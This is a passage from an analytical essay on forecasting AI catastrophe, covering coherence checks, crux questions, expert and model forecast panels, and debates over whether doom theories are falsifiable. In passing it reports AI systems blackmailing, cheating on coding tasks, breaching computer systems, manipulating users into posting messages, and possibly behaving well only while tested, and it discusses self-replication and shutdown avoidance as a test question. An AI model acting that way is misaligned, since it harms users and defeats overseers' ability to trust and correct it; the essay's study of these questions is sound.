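A critic should read the rules of both contracts before drawing that conclusion about real markets. If one contract counts deaths in a single incident and the other counts all deaths together, the prices may be consistent. Absurd prices can also last for years if few people trade, or if the profit is too small to justify tying up money until 2030.

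People make such mistakes in surveys and tournaments too. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people from their 2021 experiment for giving logically impossible answers to at least two questions, such as a 25th percentile estimate lower than their 5th percentile estimate. One participant in the 2022 tournament remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. In a milder case, the narrower version of AI Impacts' extinction question got a higher median answer, but different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves.

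Some checks involve three probabilities. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered further questions. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent, or 1 percent assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. If one person held both beliefs, her overall probability of extinction would have to be at least 1 percent times her probability that such AI arrives by 2070, so she couldn't put the chance of arrival above 22.5 percent. If she has elsewhere given 50 percent for arrival, her overall probability of extinction should be at least 0.5 percent, and one of her three numbers has to change. The check is less strict for group medians, since the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.

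These checks work on forecasts for any date, so researchers also use them on AI systems that make predictions, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025).

De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. In the market example, replacing the prices of 6 and 9 percent with 7.5 percent for both lowers the total penalty in all three cases. If AI kills fewer than 1,000 people, for instance, the total falls from 0.0117 to 0.01125.

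But the improvement is tiny, and a coherent forecast can still be far from the truth. A forecaster who gives each disaster a 75 percent chance is coherent. If AI kills fewer than 1,000 people, her penalty is 1.125, which is about a hundred times the penalty for the trader-proof 7.5 percent and almost a hundred times the penalty for the incoherent prices.

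## Questions that resolve sooner and bear on the distant outcome

Forecasters can ask narrower questions that resolve within a few years instead of directly scoring a forecast for 2100. Some of these questions cover part of what people mean by a good future. The rest are useful only because their answers are evidence about what will happen later.

### Rewriting the 80 percent claim

Suppose Musk wanted to replace his "80 percent chance of a good outcome" with questions that a judge could settle in 2036 or soon after. He might choose these four:

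| Question | Who settles it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will the world get to the end of 2035 without a single AI-caused event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage? | Three judges named in advance, using official inquiries | Harm that builds up slowly, with no single event |
| Will world output per person be at least 50 percent higher in 2035 than in 2025, after inflation? | World Bank figures | Who gets the money |
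| Will at most two of the ten largest economies be "authoritarian" in 2035? | The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index | Countries that still hold elections but leave the decisions to AI |
| Will average life satisfaction worldwide be higher in 2035 than in 2025? | Gallup's World Poll | Whether people have any say in how they live |

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that some laws on advanced AI define a critical incident using thresholds for harm similar to these.

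The question about output per person is the easiest to settle, since the World Bank will publish the figure. But it is the furthest from what Musk meant, because the average could rise by half while most people became poorer. Life satisfaction is closer to the ordinary meaning of "good", but people living comfortably under a machine dictatorship might report high satisfaction. The question about harm is too strict. If a faulty AI signalling system caused one train crash with 60 deaths, the answer would be no, although most people would still call the future good. All four questions end in 2035, so a catastrophe in 2036 would not change any of the answers.

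Musk would still need a rule for combining the four questions. Suppose he gives each an 80 percent chance of a yes and says that a good future needs all four. The chance of four yeses depends on how the answers are related. It is 80 percent if the same 20 percent of futures fail every test, and 41 percent (0.8<sup>4</sup>) if the answers are independent. If no future fails more than one test, it is 20 percent, because the four 20 percent chances of failure add up to 80 percent.

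### A worked example of a crux question

A crux question is one that can be resolved in the near term and whose answer would change how likely a person thinks a distant outcome is. The question doesn't have to describe any part of that outcome.

Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent. They agree to watch whether, by the end of 2030, independent testers find an AI system that can copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

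The researcher and the sceptic each have to estimate how likely a yes is if a catastrophe is coming and how likely it is if the world is safe. The researcher expects such systems in most futures, so she says 90 percent and 60 percent. The sceptic thinks such systems are almost impossible in a safe world, so he says 50 percent and 1 percent.

By Bayes' theorem, the researcher and the sceptic should each multiply their odds of catastrophe by their likelihood ratio for the answer. The researcher's odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A yes multiplies them by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, giving 0.375, a probability of 27.3 percent. The sceptic's odds are about 0.001, and a yes multiplies them by 50 ÷ 1, giving about 0.05, a probability of 4.8 percent. A no multiplies the researcher's odds by 10 ÷ 40 and the sceptic's by 50 ÷ 99.

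| | Researcher | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| After a yes | 27.3% | 4.8% | 22.5 |
| After a no | 5.9% | 0.05% | 5.8 |

If the answer is yes, the sceptic's estimate rises almost fiftyfold, but the gap between the two still widens because the researcher's estimate rises by more percentage points. Her estimate goes from 200 times his to less than six times his. If the answer is no, most of the gap in percentage points closes, almost entirely because the researcher lowers her estimate.

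Before the answer arrives, each expects the other's estimate to change, on average, and their own to stay the same. The researcher gives a yes a 66 percent chance, so on average she expects her estimate to stay at 20 percent and his to rise to about 3.2 percent. The sceptic gives a yes a chance of about 1 percent, so on average he expects his estimate to stay at 0.1 percent and hers to fall to about 6.1 percent. This is consistent reasoning rather than stubbornness, because anyone who expected new evidence to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already.

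The question would be less useful to them if they agreed about what the evidence meant. Suppose both thought a yes was 60 percent likely before a catastrophe and 20 percent likely in a safe world. A yes would triple both people's odds of catastrophe, raising the researcher's probability to 42.9 percent and the sceptic's to 0.3 percent. Her odds would remain about 250 times his whatever the answer was.

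### Sceptics and worried experts look for cruxes

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find such questions with 22 people who disagreed as sharply as the pair in the example. Eleven were domain experts concerned about AI risk, suggested by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

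The distant outcome was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The researchers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is precise enough for a clairvoyant to apply without asking for clarification, but a human judge would have to wait a million years to confirm a collapse.

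Eight weeks of argument changed participants' estimates very little. The median sceptic's estimate of AI risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise each other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

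One of the best cruxes was the question in the worked example, or one very like it. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap between them on average. For the median pair, the gap would shrink by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

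That result is disappointing for anyone who hoped the argument would be over by 2030. The researchers had hoped for better too, but the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out in its summary that probably no single question would settle much between people who disagree this much. If they knew of one, they would already disagree less. Ten cruxes worth 5 percent each also wouldn't necessarily close half the gap, because their answers overlap. If METR finds these abilities, for example, AI can probably also write and deploy other AI systems. The study didn't measure how much the answers overlap.

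The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to lethal new technologies or to AI systems that visibly sought power. In 2026 AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems, according to the Harvard Gazette. This is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though a break-in alone wouldn't resolve the METR question, which also requires replication and resistance to shutdown.

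Over a longer period the groups disagree much less. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median member of the concerned group gave 40 percent. Both groups thought AI would probably be better than people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90 percent, the concerned group at 88). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the disagreement is about what happens between those dates, and the answer to a question that closes in 2030 is only weak evidence about that.

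One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. A trusted colleague's change of mind is reasonable evidence that she has learned something, but if everyone waits for their colleagues to change their minds first, nobody will.

### Measuring what a question is worth

A crux is useful only if its answer could plausibly go either way. If someone thinks an event has a one in a million chance of happening, asking about it is almost useless, even if the event would raise her estimate of the distant outcome from 1 percent to 90 percent. *Roots of Disagreement* therefore uses a measure called the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change her belief.

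One standard way to calculate this is in bits. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A person's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen is zero when *p*, the probability she gives it, is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is 50 percent. The value of a question is her uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty she expects to have after learning the answer. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all her uncertainty, so dividing the question's value by her present uncertainty gives the share of the oracle's information that she expects the question to provide.

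Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the distant outcome at 25 percent and thinks a certain earlier event has a 20 percent chance of happening. Her estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Her uncertainty is 0.811 bits now and would average 0.769 afterwards, so the question is worth 0.042 bits, or about 5 percent of the oracle's answer. In their matching example, a sceptic at 1 percent would go to 3.37 percent if an event with a 20 percent chance happened and to 0.41 percent if it didn't, which makes that question worth about 9 percent by the same formula. At least half the participants in each group had a question in roughly this range, where learning the answer leaves a person, on average, nearly as uncertain as before.

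In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and which events would substantially change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened, so the events form a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then forecast each question and gave the probability they would assign to extinction if the answer were yes and if it were no.

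For comparison, the researchers took the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. The table shows the three best questions from the interviews and the two best from the sites.

| Question | Origin | Average value, as a share of an oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
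| AI restricts many people's basic freedoms, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Public site | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on the Turing test | Public site | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The forecasting sites aren't much at fault, since their users choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for signs of extinction. But a journalist who follows the most popular AI questions will learn very little about extinction risk, at least in these superforecasters' view.

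The question about basic freedoms shows how much drafting it takes to make "loss of control" resolvable. It resolves yes only if one of several things happens in a country, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10 percent of the population for three months. A judge could check these numbers. But if a government deliberately used an AI system to cut off internet access in a rebellious province, a judge who went by the numbers alone might have to answer yes even though people were still in charge.

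The study was small, and the forecasters had to make difficult conditional judgments quickly. They were also predicting their own future reactions. A superforecaster who says an event would triple her estimate of the probability of extinction may find the event less alarming when it happens than she had imagined. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether people change their minds as they said they would.

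### The persuasion tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also included questions about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group did better than either assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these simple methods do well on both.

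Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
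| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But much the same improvement in language models produced all four. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, it favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

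Like Musk's missed dates, this is a better reason to distrust the superforecasters' timing than their view of what powerful AI will do. People who fear a catastrophe sometimes treat it as proof that the superforecasters' low estimates of the chance of extinction are wrong too, but accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-run risk. The climate questions also show the danger of judging which group forecasts better from one subject. Both groups were too hopeful about green technology, and the experts' median forecast for the price of green hydrogen was further from the truth than the superforecasters'.

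Finding no correlation is also only weak evidence that none exists. The questions cover only three years, and the groups differed so little in overall accuracy that luck could easily hide a modest relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. Using Bostrom as the judge avoids having to define AGI, but it makes the answer depend on what he means by the term.

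### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public for new forecasts every few months. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 and the median member of the public 35. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62 percent by one-half gives a rough chance of 31 percent by 2035. Because the question treats 50 deaths the same as $100 billion in damage, or $2 billion per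 death, the number of deaths will usually decide the answer.

The panel also made forecasts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Respondents gave separate answers for slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, after which AI equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

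| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of progress is therefore a crux. By 2030 everyone should have a fair idea of how fast AI is progressing, and a typical expert who now says 2 percent for 2050 should then move towards 5 or 1 percent.

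The 10 percent threshold could include or exclude deaths that would have happened anyway, which amount to nearly 4 percent of the world's people in any five years. If a judge included them, a disaster would have to kill only about another 6 percent, or roughly 500 million people, to qualify, rather than more than 800 million. The MIT experts who gave much higher figures for "catastrophic" harm used a threshold of about a million deaths, so the two sets of forecasts don't necessarily conflict.

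A question about regulation almost resolved two days after the survey closed. The median expert had given a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released them, so the order didn't count. A respondent who had expected governments to begin holding back powerful models was right about what she probably cared about, but her forecast remains unresolved.

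Readers can also misunderstand what a question asks. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after critics noticed a problem with a question that asked respondents to predict other people's judgments. A respondent who thinks 30 percent of a panel will call progress "rapid" hasn't said that rapid progress is 30 percent likely. She might be certain that progress will be middling and that 30 percent of the panel will exaggerate.

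### Language models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. The forecasts come from the four highest-scoring eligible models on a general index of AI ability, with one model per family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models make new forecasts every week, and the dashboard shows the median of the four.

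On 10 September the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01 percent within twelve months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those of the LEAP experts. The models' probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5 percent.

For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 percent, well below the other three models. GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so a median of 6 means the remaining two models each gave at least 4.5 percent. All four models come from two companies and have probably learned from much the same text. They can also find LEAP's medians and other people's p(doom) with a web search. Agreement between three of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters.

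Because the models answer the same questions every week, the dashboard can show changes in their forecasts that an interview can't. Their median forecast for the top score on the ability index by March 2027 was 176. When the Forecasting Research Institute told each model to assume a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the models' estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent. The headline figures will probably change too. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, put the forecast for 2050 at less than 5 percent, a few weeks after the launch post had given 6 percent.

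AIRO also covers much smaller harms, starting at about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. Harford sees this as one of its advantages, because we can observe small losses and may learn something from them about large ones.

How much smaller disasters tell us about the largest ones depends on an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Going from a thousand deaths to 800 million takes almost six tenfold increases. If each increase makes an event three times rarer, a disaster that kills 800 million people is about 650 times rarer than one that kills a thousand, but if each makes it ten times rarer, the difference is 800,000 times. Ten years of good data on accidents that kill a thousand people would leave both possibilities open. An AI system that deliberately set out to kill everyone might not fit either pattern, since it would have little reason to stop at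 a thousand.

### Whether the models' accuracy carries over

The main argument for trusting AIRO is that language models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which combines questions about economic and other data series with questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was a specialised system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company.

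Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the test compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The Institute agrees that its adjustment for the difference grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the objection is sound. The company also notes, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

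Dominus (2026) reports in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat the market price they were given on market questions, after a correction for the number tested. The price may simply be hard to beat, but a system that copied it would also look like a superforecaster. Such a system would have no reliable price to copy on AIRO's questions about 2050.

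Other contests suggest that the models' progress is real and recent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, and that their lead was widest in the last one. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in early September 2026 two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

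None of this tests questions like AIRO's. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked people at the Institute how far the models' skill extends beyond ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that the models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen to the stock market if a certain party wins an election. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters. The weaker results on conditional questions matter for AIRO's factor of 1.42, which comes from a question of that kind.

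Policymakers usually want to know what a policy would cause, which is harder still to forecast. A bad economy might both bring a party to power and continue after it wins, so the party's victory can predict hard times without causing them. The Institute is testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Researchers can therefore check forecasts of a decision's effects in a way that real history never allows, though it is not yet clear whether models that do well at this would also be good at forecasting the effects of AI treaties.

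Alexander says that the top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts see these underestimates as a single error repeated across every question, much like the four results in the tournament. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, works badly in a field that changes this fast. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from that assumption.

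Very small probabilities are hard to check even when a model answers thousands of questions. Suppose a model gives a 0.01 percent chance to each of many independent disasters, and a critic thinks the true figure is 0.05 percent. If the critic is right, the chance that none of the disasters happens falls below 5 percent only after about 6,000 questions (0.9995<sup>6,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). AIRO's questions about smaller, more likely harms are more promising, because some of them have deadlines of six months or a year. Within a few years, anyone should be able to score the dashboard's record on those.

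There is almost no track record for forecasts with long deadlines. Alexander knows of one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and its forecasters were people. In the ideal test he describes, researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to predict what came next. They could then compare its forecasts with decades of history in an afternoon. On questions about human extinction, though, the test would still favour a model that always forecast a probability of zero.

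## Whether theories of AI catastrophe and AI safety can be tested

People can test the theory behind a probability of human extinction even if nobody can ever score the probability itself. Suppose a seismologist gives a 2 percent chance of a huge earthquake on a quiet fault in the next 500 years. None of her colleagues will live long enough to score that forecast. But her theory also implies that strain is building up along the fault by a few millimetres a year, and if instruments find no strain, she has to reconsider her theory.

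Conversely, a forecast can be testable even when the theory behind it is not. A football fan might give his team a 70 percent chance of winning each Saturday because he thinks luck evens out and the team has had too little of it so far. His friends can score his forecasts after a season or two, but no result can count against his theory, because he takes a win to mean that the luck has arrived and a defeat to mean that even more is due.

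Critics of AI forecasts often complain both that nobody can score the probability and that the theory rules nothing out. A forecaster needs to answer these complaints separately. Popper's problem with probability statements applies only to the first, because a theory about how AI systems behave can rule out observations in the ordinary way.

### The case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

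Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any observation. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. They read Yudkowsky and Soares's book as mainly claiming that today's training methods give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

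Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has evidence behind it and makes predictions about AI systems earlier and weaker than superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which they say would be unreasonable.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the book's evidence does not meet this standard. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's chatbot Grok. They say the cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human vices and that they are rare.

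Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this is like suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. She could be planning that, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

Their fourth point is that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily developers would get capable ones to behave in a friendly way, yet have said each time that the new evidence was compatible with their theory. Barnett and colleagues conclude that this method is closer to theology than to science. They wouldn't say the same of belief in a flat Earth, which is false but at least starts from something people see.

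These charges are not fully consistent. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. If the theory predicts such plots, failing to find them is evidence against it, so the theory is testable. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid refutation by reinterpreting what they said. That would be a fair complaint about how the two defend the theory, but it wouldn't show that the theory makes no testable predictions.

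Their own explanation, "human drives", also rules out very little. People have cheated, blackmailed and committed genocide, so almost any misbehaviour by an AI system has a human precedent. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point reply on LessWrong, offers as an exception a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it online, although people have founded cults around symbols too. S.K. adds that human drives in AI would not be very reassuring, since making AI safe might then be as hard as keeping the Germans from Nazism.

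### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky's defenders often say that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who watches a beginner play chess against a grandmaster can predict the winner without predicting a single move. If superintelligence is like the grandmaster, Yudkowsky can be confident that people will lose without knowing what AI will do next year.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a timetable. But the spectator's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and nobody has a record of games against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, and they came to love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They argue that training will be just as poor a guide to the goals an AI system ends up with.

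Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between natural selection and AI training fails. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts every connection directly, so they compare it with a child's upbringing instead. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

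Researchers could test this part of the dispute now by training a hundred small models on different material and asking experts to predict, from the material alone, how each model will behave in situations not covered in its training. Predictions no better than chance would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, while nearly perfect ones would favour Barnett and colleagues, although Yudkowsky could still say that motives become unpredictable only in much more capable systems.

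A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objects that demanding empirical evidence begs the question, because if the argument is that dangerous behaviour won't appear until AI is very capable, its absence today doesn't refute it. The commenter is right that an argument can be a good reason to worry before anything has gone wrong, just as an engineer can condemn a bridge's design before anyone builds it. But the engineer's calculations use measured strengths of steel and concrete, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for measurements of that kind, not for a disaster to happen first.

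S.K. argues that no existing AI system could survive without people or take over the world, so a system that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. If so, a year without murderous plots was about equally likely whether AI motives are alien or friendly, and the millions of harmless conversations that Barnett and colleagues mention are almost no evidence either way. S.K. also thinks today's best systems probably recognise when researchers are testing them.

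On this view, an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence of safety. The view is coherent, and it may be true even if nobody can check it. But it means that a very high probability of doom has to rest almost entirely on the argument from evolution and others like it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, they must count its absence as some evidence against it. Suppose they gave the kind of cheating they list a 90 percent chance of appearing if AI drives are alien and a 30 percent chance if AI is easy to make nice. Seeing it would then triple the odds of alien drives, and not seeing it would cut those odds to a seventh (0.1 ÷ 0.7). They could avoid such a large drop by saying cheating was unlikely on either theory, perhaps 3 percent against 1 percent. Seeing it would still triple the odds,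 while not seeing it would lower them by only about 2 percent. But then it would be odd to say the cases look just like what the theory predicts.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In 2021, four years before the book, Yudkowsky tried to name observations that would distinguish his view from Christiano's. That September, in a conversation they published, he responded to an essay by Christiano on how quickly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly smooth change, with the world economy visibly speeding up well before any catastrophe, whereas Yudkowsky expected business more or less as usual until the world suddenly began to end.

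In a later conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, tried to turn this into bets. The main obstacle was that Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought his own view fitted the present world very well, so both would consult the same graphs and make the same forecast. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a steady trend, hearing Christiano agree to bet that it would continue, and having to protest, "No that is MY trend".

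Cotra suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise faster than their trends over two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about what would count as a break in a trend. He also expected companies to target the benchmarks, which would keep scores on trend even if they no longer meant much.

They did find some possible signs. The table includes the one clear bet, which they reached in November 2021.

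| Observation | Whose view it would favour | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spends $10 trillion training one AI model | Christiano's | Not yet |
| Fairly good programmers ordinarily earn $20 million a year | Christiano's | Not yet |
| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before AI greatly speeds up world growth | Yudkowsky's, tentatively | Proof with heavy AI involvement, November 2026 |
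| AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Yudkowsky's | Yes, July 2025 |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the spending and the salaries could only support Christiano's view. Since Christiano hadn't said when they would happen, their absence in any particular year wouldn't count against him.

Christiano gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30 percent to perhaps 50. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for a gold medal, because he had given it twice the probability. Without one, Christiano would earn about an eighth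 of a bit (log₂ (0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13).

Christiano lost the bet and confirmed the result, according to a comment under his post. More than three years earlier, he had stated how the result would change his views, which hardly anyone in this debate does. But he had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and revealed little about deep facts about intelligence. He and Yudkowsky had looked for other claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

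They have since had something like a second result, on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude on 20 November 2026. The organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct.

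It isn't quite the event they discussed, because Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, although he says that Claude often "outpaced" him. Even if it counts, it is only weak evidence for one view over the other. In 2021 Christiano gave a one in three chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7 percent a year, and soon added that such a proof wouldn't be very surprising. Yudkowsky gave 40 percent for a proof before the end of the world if the end was about five years away, and 65 percent if it was further off. Their conditions differ, but if the numbers are taken at face value, the proof favours Yudkowsky by a ratio of between 1.2 to 1 and 2 to 1. It also overlaps as evidence with the Olympiad result, since both depended on AI getting better at mathematics.

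Both results concern how suddenly AI improves. Neither tests Yudkowsky's claim about what AI will want, because an AI system that proves great theorems could be harmless or deadly. Christiano wrote that it was "fine and symmetrical" if he and Yudkowsky agreed about all the evidence and differed only about the final stage, but that Yudkowsky then couldn't say events had discredited Christiano's way of thinking.

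### A probability of zero

The same test applies to optimists. In November 2026 Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI under the name @8teAPi. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", but gives a 5 percent chance that people will have given up every human body for silicon by then.

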